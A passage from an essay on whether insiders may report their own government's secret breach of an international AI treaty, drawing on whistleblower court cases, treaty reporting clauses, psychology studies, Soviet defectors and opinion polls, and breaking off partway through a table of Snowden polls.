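The jury acquitted Ponting anyway. Jurors do not give reasons, so they may have rejected the judge's view of the state or thought the prosecution was unfair. The verdict did not change the law. Parliament later replaced section 2 with the Official Secrets Act 1989, which has no wording about the interest of the state. Prosecutors used the 1989 Act against David Shayler.

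McCowan's view is hard to accept as a moral claim. If the state's interests were whatever the government decided, no government could act against them, and accusing a minister of harming the country would make no sense. He had a better point about authority, since someone has to decide what the country's interests require while a government is in office. But Ponting wanted to give Parliament, to which ministers answer, accurate information about a decision they had already taken, not to change policy towards Argentina.

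The engineer could make the same point by going to a member of parliament. That point would be harder to make after going to the treaty body, because ministers do not answer to foreign inspectors as they do to Parliament. Ponting's jury might have been much less sympathetic if he had sent his documents to Argentina.

### McBride and the soldier's oath

The Australian courts considered whether an oath of service allows a soldier to disobey orders in the public interest. David McBride served as a legal officer in Afghanistan in 2011 and 2013. He came to believe that commanders were investigating special forces soldiers over civilian deaths for appearances, without real grounds to suspect a crime. He removed 235 documents from defence premises, 207 of them classified secret, and gave many to journalists.

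McBride tried official channels first. The federal police told him in May 2014 that his information did not disclose a crime. He then complained to the military's inspector general, but gave documents to two journalists before the inquiry finished. In August 2015 the inspector general told him that many of his complaints could not be substantiated, although some search warrants had been invalid. The following year he gave a larger set of documents to Daniel Oakes of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation.

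Section 73A of Australia's Defence Act makes it a crime for a member of the armed forces to pass on military information outside the course of official duty. McBride's lawyers argued that his duty came from his oath to serve the sovereign, who must care for the whole nation, and so included acting in the public interest. Consortium News' *Judges Weighing Appeal By Whistleblower Who Exposed Cover-Up of Australian War Crimes* (2025) reports that they compared him to a ship's captain who must disobey an order to avoid a collision. The prosecutor replied that for a soldier, to "serve" includes obeying commands.

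The trial judge, David Mossop, sided with the prosecution in November 2023. When McBride sought leave to appeal, Chief Justice Lucy McCallum called his argument "an ambitious one", according to AAP's *War crime whistleblower loses appeal, flags guilty plea*. The court refused, and he pleaded guilty the next day. In May 2024 Mossop sentenced him to five years and eight months in prison.

McBride appealed again after the sentence. Mondaq's *McBride heads to the High Court after his sentence stands on appeal* reports that the appeal judges agreed that soldiers' sworn duty involves following orders, not breaking them. In the last ruling, *McBride v The King* (2025), all seven justices of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, refused to hear the case on 9 October 2025, finding insufficient reason to doubt the decision below. McBride left prison on parole on 13 August 2026 after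 serving 27 months, according to SBS News' *Whistleblower David McBride released from prison after successful parole bid* (2026).

The rulings count against a soldier who relies on a general duty to the public, but they are less relevant to an insider who can point to a specific breach of law. McBride said in his police interviews that he had a legal obligation to expose crime, but the ACT Supreme Court noted that his lawyers did not try to prove his claims at sentencing. Mossop called his allegations vague. The engineer, by contrast, could identify one run, one limit and one missing declaration. Australian soldiers also swear to discharge their duty "according to law", and an implementing law that bound the ministry would give those words a more specific meaning than McBride could.

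Mossop accepted that McBride had not acted for money or to help Australia's adversaries, but still gave him a long sentence. The judge compared the case with that of Lappas, an intelligence analyst who gave a sex worker a top secret report to sell to a foreign power. Lappas was sentenced to 27 months and had to serve only six of them. The comparison is rough, because Lappas was seriously ill and his offences carried much lower maximum penalties. Still, a court that punished mainly for disloyalty would surely have treated Lappas, who tried to sell secrets, more harshly than McBride, who thought he was defending his fellow soldiers.

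McBride also lost control of how his disclosure was used. He had wanted to show that the army was investigating its soldiers too much, but Oakes used the documents in a series of articles in 2017 about alleged unlawful killings by Australian special forces. The public may well have gained from the articles. But an engineer who gives a newspaper evidence of a treaty breach, hoping to save the treaty, should expect that the newspaper might use it to argue that the treaty has failed.

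### A secret vote and an unpopular treaty

Two changes to the example make the engineer's position harder. In the first, parliament met in secret and approved the run. The engineer can no longer say that a ministry bypassed the legislature, and the objection that no employee may overrule elected leaders becomes much stronger. Telling a member of parliament, as Ponting did, would achieve little if the members already know.

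A parliamentary committee of six people with security clearances usually has no power to change the law, and its approval of a breach shows only that the ministry did not act entirely alone. A vote of the whole chamber is closer to a decision by the state, but it does not release the country from the treaty. Parliament could have done that by requiring the government to give notice of withdrawal. Instead, it has decided to keep the benefits of the treaty while breaking it, and has hidden this from voters and the other parties to the treaty.

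An engineer loyal to the constitution may have to accept such a vote if the constitution allows it. An engineer loyal to the people has a reason to tell them how their representatives voted, since they cannot otherwise hold anyone to account. That reason supports a report to the press much more than a private report to the treaty body, which would inform foreign governments while the engineer's fellow citizens still did not know.

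In the second variation, the public has turned against the treaty. A political party wins an election after promising to leave it, but delays giving notice of withdrawal because it wants the other member states to keep to their limits for as long as possible. Meanwhile, the ministry starts the run. If the engineer reveals the run, most voters may applaud the ministry.

If voters want to leave the treaty, loyalty to the people seems to count against disclosure, at least if it means doing what they want. But those voters have not necessarily agreed to cheat on the treaty, and they may not have considered what the other parties would do if they found out. Someone loyal to the country's lawful procedures can also argue that the government should give notice and wait, as the treaty provides, and that an unpopular commitment remains in force, just as an unpopular tax does.

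Once the state had lawfully left the treaty, an engineer who still wanted to tell foreigners about new training runs would have to rely on loyalty to humanity. The engineer would need to show, by something like Fabre's standard, that the runs threatened people's fundamental rights.

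## Treaty clauses that protect or require reporting

States writing an AI treaty could settle much of the dispute over the engineer by agreeing that anyone who learns of a breach may, or even must, report it to the treaty body. Each state would then have authorised the engineer's report in advance. Disarmament writers have proposed such clauses since the 1950s, and at least one draft AI treaty now contains one.

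### Inspection by the people

*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) contains the best-known early version of the idea. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, led the study, which examined how inspectors could police a ban on missiles and other major weapons. Physical inspection would always leave gaps, because a state could hide a workshop or switch to a technique the inspectors did not expect, but the state would still need workers. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work. A single defector from such a workforce could reveal the whole effort.

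He therefore wanted disarmament agreements to oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate, a method he called "inspection by the people". The inspectorate would protect those who came forward and help them move abroad if necessary. People would write to its published address, and inspectors would constantly post test letters from around the country to check whether anyone was intercepting the mail. Melman thought public support as broad as a six-country poll suggested could have frustrated Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s. That seems optimistic, given how many Germans supported evading the Treaty of Versailles.

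*Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993) describes several other proposals from the period. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revised United Nations Charter under which anyone who knew of a violation "shall immediately report" it and no nation could penalise them. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, paid by the accused government and refunded if the information proved wrong. Lewis Bohn, an arms control analyst, wanted every party to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the treaty body. A government's failure to publicise this law would itself be a major violation.

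After the Cold War, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, revived the idea of citizen reporting for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. The treaty would require each party to write into national law its citizens' right and civic duty to report violations. Telling an international body about secret military work would then be a legal right and duty instead of treason. Rotblat argued that such laws would only support an agreement the government had already made on its citizens' behalf.

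This is the compliance argument in legislative form. Rotblat did not expect legislation to be enough, because reporting on one's own government goes against traditional loyalties. He thought persuading people to do it would take a considerable educational effort.

Governments have been reluctant to adopt the idea. According to the workshop report *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), some participants in the negotiations for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons proposed a "Rotblat clause" to establish and protect citizen reporting, but the states did not agree to it. No nuclear-armed state took part in those negotiations, so the clause failed even among states without nuclear weapons.

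### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

By then, a group of lawyers, doctors and scientists had turned the idea into detailed treaty language. They released a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention in 1997 and a revised version in 2007. Weiss, a member of the group, explains in *Taking the Law Seriously* (2011) that they wanted to show that such a treaty was feasible and did not expect states to sign the text as it stood. The United Nations circulated the revised version at the request of Costa Rica and Malaysia.

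Article VII requires people to report any violation to the convention's Agency, and this duty overrides secrecy obligations in national security laws and employment contracts. No state may arrest, prosecute or try someone for giving the Agency or a national authority information about a known or suspected violation. Anyone whose safety is at risk has a right to asylum in every other member state. Someone who reports a violation can appeal to the Agency if a national authority rules against them because of the report, and the Agency's decision is final. The drafters put brackets around points they had found hard to settle, including the words "in good faith" and a power to pay rewards.

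Another provision could help an engineer who worked on the training run before reporting it. People who admit to a violation before the Agency hears of it from someone else may escape punishment, depending on how serious the violation was and whether its consequences are still reversible. Weiss notes that it would be unusual to give an international agency what amounts to a prosecutor's power.

Weiss also thinks the convention may go too far in requiring every party to pass implementing laws, because waiting for them could delay disarmament. For the engineer, those laws would be worth some delay, because a British judge could not apply Article VII without such a law.

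### Permission, protection and duty

The Model Convention permits reporting, protects those who report, and makes reporting a duty. An AI treaty could adopt any one of these provisions without the others. The table assumes that the clause has become part of the engineer's national law.

| | What the state agrees to | What changes for the engineer | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The treaty body may receive secrets about a breach | The report is lawful | The ministry may still find a pretext for dismissal |
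| Protection | Nobody may punish a person for reporting | The engineer should keep their liberty and job | The report may still count as a wrong that the state has agreed not to punish |
| Duty | Anyone who knows of a breach must report it | The engineer can say that the law required the report | Silence becomes unlawful, even where reporting is dangerous |

A clause permitting employees to report to the treaty body does the most to answer the charge of betrayal. A prosecutor relying on section 793(d) of the US Code could no longer argue that the treaty's inspectors were not entitled to the information. The clause would also limit the engineer's promise of secrecy, because a state that has authorised such reports cannot reasonably claim that its employees promised never to make them.

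A duty to report would answer the objection that the engineer puts private judgement above that of elected leaders, since the legislature would already have decided that people must report. It would also create the obligation that the Nuremberg judges did not find when they refused to convict Ernst von Weizsäcker for failing to warn Moscow. But the duty would apply to everyone who knew of the training run, including a junior technician in a country where reporting it could be punished with life in prison.

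A general duty to report would also encourage people to report trivial suspicions to protect themselves. Rotblat feared that a flood of reports could overwhelm the system, and that a government planning to cheat might cause one deliberately. A more sensible clause would impose the duty only on officials who prepare or sign the state's declarations, and would permit and protect reporting by everyone else.

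### Article X of a draft AI treaty

One of the most detailed AI treaty clauses on reporting is *Article X* of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Article X mainly protects people who report. It calls insiders a key source of information but does not require them to report.

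The clause covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information, so the engineer would qualify. It also covers relatives and close associates who help with the report or are in danger because of it. A whistleblower must give the information to the treaty body or to "a Party", which on an ordinary reading includes a rival government. The clause therefore protects a report to a rival, which is the disclosure that looks most like spying, but not a report to a newspaper, which is the one German law treats most leniently when the secret is illegal. Including rival governments makes it easier to get a report checked, but it undermines the engineer's argument that telling the treaty body is different from telling a rival. Limiting the clause to the treaty body and domestic channels would make it easier to defend at home.

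The whistleblower must act in good faith and give credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. The examples include hidden chips, undeclared data centres and false declarations. Article X does not define good faith or clearly protect an honest mistake. If the engineer reports the two-stage run and the ministry's reading of the treaty turns out to be right, the ministry could argue that there was no violation and so no protection. The Model Convention avoids this problem by covering "suspected" violations.

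Parties must "prohibit and prevent" retaliation, including dismissal, threats, imprisonment, restrictions on movement, and "civil or criminal actions". On its face, this would rule out a prosecution for treason or under the Espionage Act. But an American court that followed *Medellín* would probably read the clause as a promise that Congress would legislate. Under the Model Convention, a person "cannot be arrested, prosecuted or tried", which reads more like a rule that a judge could apply directly.

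Article X voids confidentiality agreements that purport to limit protected reports. This would cover an engineer's secrecy agreement with a contractor, but not a secrecy statute. Unlike the Model Convention, Article X does not expressly override national security laws. A prosecutor could accept that reporting the run was protected and still charge the engineer with disclosing the model's design, which was in the same files. Drafters could reduce this risk by listing what a report may contain, such as the site, date and size of the run.

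The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft also requires the treaty body to maintain secure, confidential channels that allow anonymous reports. Each party must set up domestic channels that connect to them, and revealing a protected identity without authority violates the treaty. Rotblat suggested ignoring anonymous reports to keep out hoaxes. Anonymity seems reasonable for AI, since inspectors can look for a hall full of chips without knowing who reported it. But it would do little to protect someone if only a dozen people knew of the training run.

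Parties must offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue safe-conduct papers and arrange secure transit. Mistreating a whistleblower also violates the treaty, so a state that put the engineer on trial would commit a second breach that is much harder to hide than the first.

A credible report can also lead to an inspection at short notice. If a majority of the treaty's Executive Council approves the inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Without some power like this, the engineer might take a great risk and achieve nothing.

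In the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025, the Executive Council would start with only the United States and China as members. If inspections required a majority vote, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. An engineer in either country would also have to assume that a report to the treaty body would reach their country's main rival.

The same agreement would make some breaches easier for insiders to recognise. It would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites, so a technician could spot a violation by counting chips without knowing how many FLOP a run had used.

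### How well whistleblower programmes might work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as one of six layers of verification. Three others rely on security features in chips or on devices attached to them, and the remaining two are staff interviews and national intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could start them soon. Baker and colleagues have in mind narrow, non-public reports, so their proposal fits a report to the treaty body better than a leak to the press.

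They are less confident than Scher and Thiergart that such programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a state needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

A simple calculation suggests that a covert programme is much more likely to be reported when many people know of it. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is more than 99.99 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If only 20 know, the chance is about 18 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because a ministry would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. A covert training run might involve only about as many people as the smaller group, whereas Melman's missile programme would have involved a number closer to the larger one.

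That group may also shrink. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. People would presumably still install the chips and arrange the electricity supply, but they might not know what the chips were for.

Scher nevertheless concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Some of the 28 possible mechanisms he lists would make it harder for insiders to stay silent. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they may interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI organisations could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly attest that no banned research was under way. An engineer asked to attest would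 have to tell the truth, lie or refuse to sign. Scher concedes that attestations would not work against a highly competent adversary. He also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but this would make it very difficult for the researcher to speak against that country's defence ministry.

Scher recommends strong incentives for whistleblowers where possible. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could not count on collecting penalties from a state, so it would probably need a separate fund for rewards.

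Rewards also make the charge of betrayal easier to believe. If a rival government helps run the treaty body, a reward from that body can look like payment for defecting. Rotblat thought rewards might encourage false reports, though he accepted paying expenses. Paying for legal help and resettlement would give the engineer much of what they need without making them look like they sold a secret.

Scher also proposes that major world leaders publicly declare that joining a covert AI project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders, and that they encourage whistleblowing. He cites a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Schlesinger issued it after learning that the CIA had helped one of the men behind the burglary of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist's office. The replies filled nearly 700 pages, but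 the public learned of their contents only after the New York Times reported on some of the activities in December 1974. The case shows that a clear order from the top can bring out a great deal of information, but that the agency can still keep it secret.

A leader's declaration would make it harder to present the ministry's order as the will of the state. It would not legally permit the engineer to disclose secrets unless the leader had the power to grant that permission and did so.

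### If the state ignores the clause

A state willing to break the treaty's limits may also ignore the clause on whistleblowers, or never enact it. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, was sympathetic to inspection by the people but thought its hardest requirement was the public's willingness to report. He expected people who faced contradictory government policies to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. Repealing secrecy laws would not remove the fear of informal reprisals. The engineer would face this kind of contradiction between a published law that invites a report and a classified order that forbids it, given by people who also control the engineer's job.

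How much the clause protects the engineer depends on who is behind the breach. If one ministry is hiding the run from the rest of the government, the engineer can rely on an enacted clause in court, and an independent judge may apply it. If the head of government has approved the run and the courts are compliant, the ban on prosecution offers little protection, and the domestic channel may be a trap. An appeal under the Model Convention would then produce a ruling that the state could ignore.

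Other states grant asylum, so the engineer's own government cannot cancel it, but the engineer must first leave the country. Portnoy pointed out that it is hard to protect an informer's right to travel against a hostile government, and safe-conduct papers do not solve that problem. Vladimir Pasechnik could defect because the Soviet authorities had let him travel to France on business. A ministry could ban foreign travel for everyone who worked on the run, or keep their families at home when they travelled.

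A reporting channel abroad is harder for the state to disable. The state could block access from inside the country, but the treaty body could detect this by regularly sending test messages from each country, a modern version of Melman's test letters. Portnoy preferred the post to the offices Szilard proposed, where informers could walk in with their families and receive asylum, because the post intruded less on national sovereignty.

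Portnoy suggested forwarding reports to an adversary government, which would check them against its own satellite pictures and intelligence before anyone confronted the accused state. This could filter out false alarms, but sending reports to a rival would put the engineer at risk under section 97a of the German code. The treaty body could avoid this by employing its own analysts.

A government's public commitment to reporting can also still have some effect after the government breaches the treaty. In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population report disarmament violations to an international agency. According to the newspaper report that Portnoy quotes, Khrushchev solemnly accepted and offered to sign such a proposal at any time. He gave up nothing by saying so, and no treaty followed. A sustained campaign would be harder to reverse.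 Portnoy thought that publicly encouraging people to report would leave officials unsure of the government's real policy, making a secret violation harder to organise.

Long before anyone starts a covert run, other states can also check whether a government has enacted the clause. An AI treaty could require each party to send its whistleblower law to the treaty body, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention report their implementing measures. It could also withhold some benefits, such as access to shared AI infrastructure, until the law was in force. Rotblat relied on similar pressure for dictatorships, reasoning that a country like Saddam Hussein's Iraq would have to accept the reporting clause or stay outside the treaty and face sanctions and strict import controls.

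A government could still pass the law without intending to obey it. To punish the engineer, it would then have to hold the trial in secret, bring an unrelated charge, or explain to its own courts why its published statute did not apply.

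## Would the framing change what insiders decide?

A clause that protects reporting helps only if someone who knows of the run decides to use it. The engineer might find that decision easier if they saw reporting as upholding the country's law. No published experiment appears to have tested this on people who hold state secrets. The nearest evidence comes from studies of ordinary workers and from two scientists who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. It suggests the framing would affect most insiders slightly and a few more strongly.

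### How it might work

An engineer who thinks the run is unfair to the countries that kept the treaty may still feel that reporting it would be disloyal. If the engineer comes to see the treaty as the country's own commitment, loyalty becomes a reason to report and no longer conflicts with fairness.

The framing could also turn a personal choice into a duty. The engineer would only have to judge whether the law required a declaration, not whether the ministry's policy was wise. That might help someone reluctant to overrule superiors, and it would give the engineer a way to explain the decision to colleagues and family afterwards, but it would not reduce the fear of prison.

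### Essays on fairness and loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked 142 people online to write a short essay on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Willingness averaged 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays, a gap of just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.47). A person picked at random from the fairness group would be more willing to report than one picked from the loyalty group about 63 per cent of the time.

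A repeat with 151 people, which presented the essays and the ratings as separate studies, found a smaller gap. In another experiment, 157 people wrote about fairness or loyalty among workers on the same website. They then saw careless work, supposedly by another worker, and could say whether that person had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies. The fairness group again scored higher.

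The essays mattered most when the offender was close to the participant. In the first experiment, willingness to report a family member was 4.44 in the fairness group and 3.56 in the loyalty group, but the groups hardly differed in their willingness to report strangers. The engineer has probably never met the defence minister but works beside the people who keep the run going. Loyalty is likely to matter more if that team is small and close.

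These experiments do not test the compliance argument, because they set fairness against loyalty, whereas the argument is that both favour reporting. They also had no neutral group, so it is unclear whether the fairness essays encouraged reporting or the loyalty essays discouraged it. Waytz and colleagues suggested presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society, but did not test this. In a newspaper article about their research, Waytz, Dungan and Young conceded that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets.

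Newer work casts some doubt on the original effect. *Conflicting Loyalties* (Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) used similar essays in two experiments and found no significant overall difference between the fairness and loyalty groups. The table shows the effect size in each study, and the last two figures are approximate conversions from the published statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Advantage of fairness over loyalty (d) |
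|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | 142 | Imagined offences | 0.47 |
| Waytz and colleagues | 151 | Imagined offences | 0.36 |
| Waytz and colleagues | 157 | A careless online worker | 0.37 |
| Van Houwelingen and colleagues | 393 | A dishonest online worker | About 0.17, not significant |
| Van Houwelingen and colleagues | 192 | A careless online worker | About 0.19, not significant |

The newer results point in the same direction as the older ones, so the effect may be real but about half the size first reported.

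Van Houwelingen and colleagues were more interested in conflicts between two loyalties. They expected abstract thinkers to give more weight to large groups, such as society, and concrete thinkers to give more weight to the colleague in front of them. Among participants who had written about loyalty, those who tended to think more abstractly were readier to report. In the second experiment, the loyalty group scored 5.09 when the offence had supposedly happened a year earlier and 4.44 when it had happened the day before. That difference would narrowly miss significance on a standard two-sided test.

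This is the best experimental support for the idea that loyalty can favour reporting. To follow the compliance argument, the engineer would have to think about the country and its commitments, which are abstract, instead of the people in the next office. But the engineer would have to do so while the run was under way, and the loyalty group was least willing to report a recent offence. A third study, based on a questionnaire, gives little reason to expect an appeal to humanity to work broadly, because identifying with all humanity was almost unrelated to approving of whistleblowing across the whole sample (a correlation of 0.06).

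### What federal employees did

Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, studied real decisions using a 2010 survey answered by 42,020 US federal employees. Of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act and 1,312 had told nobody.

Concern for other people and for society predicted reporting better than any of the other 13 factors in the analysis. Each extra point of this concern on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, while each extra point of concern about loyalty multiplied them by 0.88. Of these employees, 57 per cent reported. One more point of concern for others would raise that share to about 64 per cent, and one less point of concern about loyalty would raise it to about 60 per cent. The loyalty result became only marginally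 significant once Dungan and colleagues allowed for how often the wrongdoing happened and what it cost.

Loyalty predicted what employees said they would do in an imagined case much better than it predicted what they actually did, and it had the largest effect of any factor in the imagined case. A framing that eases the conflict over loyalty might therefore change what engineers say they would do more than what they do.

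The survey's loyalty questions were about harming the agency's reputation, getting someone into trouble and seeming disloyal, not about loyalty to the country or its laws. The survey's measure of concern for others may have captured some of that wider loyalty, because it included statements about the importance of public service. If so, the officials who reported already saw themselves as serving something larger than their agency, which is roughly the view the engineer would take by accepting the compliance argument. The survey cannot show that adopting this view caused anyone to report, because people answered after they had acted and may have described their values to fit what they had done.

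Employees who worried that they lacked proof, or that the matter was not serious enough, were also less likely to have reported it. A treaty with a numerical limit could help, since an engineer who can compare a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a limit of 10²⁴ has less reason for doubt than one who only thinks the project is reckless. Such a limit might encourage reporting more than any appeal to loyalty would.

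Moral concerns did not predict whether employees reported inside or outside their agency. Employees were more likely to report internally if they thought their agency was fair or if it had taught them about whistleblowing. These data do not show that moral views affect whether an engineer would choose the treaty body or a rival's embassy, though one who accepts the compliance argument might prefer the treaty body.

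### Legal duties

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, tested more directly whether a duty would make reporting easier. They gave a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees imagined cases of illegal conduct at work and compared four legal tools: protection from retaliation, a duty to report, fines for silence and monetary rewards. Rewards sometimes reduced reporting, perhaps because payment makes a moral act seem like a transaction. A duty had more effect on women than on men, who cared more about the size of a reward.

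The effect of these tools also depended on how serious people found the misconduct, and outside incentives mattered much more when they did not find it serious. An engineer who believes the secret model could kill thousands of people may not need a legal duty as a reason to act, while one who regards the missing declaration as a paperwork offence may need more than a reminder of the treaty. The duty would probably matter most to someone who thinks the run is wrong but doubts that it is an engineer's place to object. However, ratification alone would not normally create such a duty for an individual.

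*Decentralized enforcement in organizations* (Feldman and Lobel, 2008), an earlier survey of American and Israeli employees, found that people were most likely to go to the government or the media when a violation involved the whole organisation or its top managers, as a run ordered by a ministry would. It also found that social norms predicted reporting better than the losses people expected to suffer. An engineer may privately find the compliance argument convincing and still not act on it if everyone in the laboratory would call the report treason.

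### Two Soviet scientists

Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek faced a decision much closer to the engineer's. Both held senior posts in Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that developed the Soviet weapons. Pasechnik's institute was one of those set up to get around the Biological Weapons Convention, according to The Spectator (1993), which published his first interview.

Pasechnik may not have understood the purpose of his work at first. Hidden Wiltshire, a local history site for the county where he later lived, says his laboratory began work in 1981 and that he realised within two years that it was part of a weapons network. The site attributes his defection to conscience. That is thin evidence, and fear of what the weapons could do might trouble a scientist's conscience as much as a broken treaty. As a director he presumably knew that the work was forbidden, but it is unclear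 how much that mattered to him or what he believed about American compliance.

More is known about Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 to 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1998), recounts that near the start of his career a KGB officer told him that the convention banned biological weapons, that the United States had signed it too, and that the Americans were lying. Alibek believed him, worked on such weapons for well over a decade, and rose almost to the top of the organisation.

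Alibek knew that his state had broken a treaty, but he did not object, because he thought the other side had broken it too. He began to change his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw no sign of an active weapons programme. Britain and the United States had sought the exchange that included this visit after Pasechnik's defection, so Pasechnik's disclosure helped give Alibek evidence that only the Soviet Union was cheating.

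Alibek did not disclose what he knew immediately after that discovery. He told The Independent that after the trip he resigned from the army and went to Kazakhstan, where he was born, hoping to become a citizen and work for his country. But its government also wanted biological weapons, and the KGB had him followed. He left for the United States in 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed in the month of his American visit, so the state that had ratified the convention no longer had any claim on his loyalty. His reasons for leaving included disillusionment, fear and frustrated hopes as well as principle.

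Both men gave their public accounts years later, from countries that had taken them in and had reason to welcome a story about conscience. *Biohazard* opens with the convention's words about banning these weapons "for the sake of all mankind", but an epigraph from 1998 is weak evidence of what Alibek was thinking in 1992. Ellsberg, too, gave his fullest explanation of his oath to the Constitution after he had acted. People may use legal language to explain decisions they made for other reasons.

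The many colleagues who said nothing are also evidence. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians, and credits Pasechnik with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the work. That was 14 years after ratification. If 3,000 people understood what they were working on, a probability of about 1 in 4,300 for each person would give an even chance that at least one came forward in that time. The 1 per cent in the earlier calculation about whistleblower programmes looks very optimistic by comparison. But Soviet scientists could seldom travel and had nobody safe to tell, so their silence does not show that they approved.

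### Which insiders it could move

The experiments involved small wrongs and almost no risk, whereas the engineer could face years in prison. People also overestimate their own courage. Dungan and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which only 9.4 per cent of participants reported wrongdoing when they had the chance. In the federal survey, fear of reprisals did not predict who had reported, but those employees were mostly risking a promotion or a job, so we should not assume the result holds for people facing life sentences. Most participants were also American or European. Waytz and colleagues note that surveys in Japan, China and Taiwan found people less inclined than Americans to see whistleblowing as ethical, so the framing might meet more resistance there.

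The framing also cannot affect people who do not know of a breach. A technician may see the chips but not the size of the training run, and an engineer who knows its size may have no way to check whether the state declared it. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring laboratories to teach staff the limits and by letting those staff ask the treaty body whether it has a declaration for a particular site.

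Among those who do know, the most likely to respond are people who already think the run is wrong and feel more loyal to the country than to their team, but doubt their right to act. Lawyers and officials who prepare the state's declarations fit this description best, because complying with the treaty is already their job. The engineer might fit it too, especially after asking a superior and getting no answer. Someone who has already resigned has fewer colleagues to betray, and the framing might affect what they reveal and to whom.

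Alibek's history suggests another group of insiders, who accept the breach only because they believe that rivals are cheating. Telling them that the treaty is their country's law would probably achieve little until they had reason to think that others were obeying it. Published inspection results from rival countries might provide that reason, if the insiders could read them and trusted the inspectors. But a ministry can choose whom it admits to a covert programme, and it would probably pick people who trust its account of the rival. It could then tell them that the rival is cheating, as the KGB officer told Alibek.

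## Would the public at home accept it?

An insider's fate depends partly on public opinion. A jury acquitted Clive Ponting against the judge's advice, and Feldman and Lobel found that social norms help predict whether people report at all. No pollster appears to have asked about someone who exposed their own state's breach of an AI treaty. The nearest evidence comes from polls about American leakers, experiments on treaty-breaking policies, and research on people who criticise their own group. It suggests that the public would be divided over the engineer and that mentioning the treaty would raise support a little, though whom the engineer told might matter more.

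### Polls on the Pentagon Papers

Gallup asked Americans about the Pentagon Papers from 25 to 28 June 1971, less than two weeks after the New York Times began publishing them. Gallup (2021) reports that 57 per cent had heard or read about the articles. Of those, 58 per cent said the newspapers had done the right thing and 29 per cent the wrong thing. Republicans approved by 50 to 36 per cent, although a Republican president was trying to stop publication. But the question was about the newspapers, so the result does not show what people thought of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the papers.

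Another pollster, Harris, got less consistent answers that summer. According to *The Polls* (1971), 70 per cent agreed that such documents should stay unpublished if there was any doubt about national security. In the same survey, 58 per cent agreed that a democracy had to tell people the truth about how the country got into the war, so at least 28 per cent must have agreed with both. The ministry would talk about security and the engineer about honesty, and many people would probably agree with whichever argument they had heard last.

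### Polls on Edward Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about its mass collection of telephone and internet records. His case resembles the engineer's more closely than Ellsberg's does, because the programme he exposed was still running.

Pollsters asked the public very different questions about Snowden's leak. Gallup, in *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013), asked whether it was right or wrong for him to share the information with the press. Pew Research Center, in *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013), asked whether the leak served or harmed the public interest. Rasmussen Reports, in *Questions* (2013), first told people that some called him a heroic whistleblower and others a traitor who had endangered lives. Quinnipiac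 University, in *U.S. Voters Say Snowden Is Whistle-Blower, Not Traitor* (2013), asked whether he was "more of a traitor, or more of a whistle-blower".

| Pollster | Dates in 2013 | Sample | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 10–11 June | 1,008 adults | Right: 44% | Wrong: 42% |
| Pew Research Center | 12–16 June | 1,512 adults | Serves the public interest: 49% | Harms it: 44% |
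| Rasmussen Reports | 17–18 June | 1,000 adults | Hero: 12% | Traitor: 21% |
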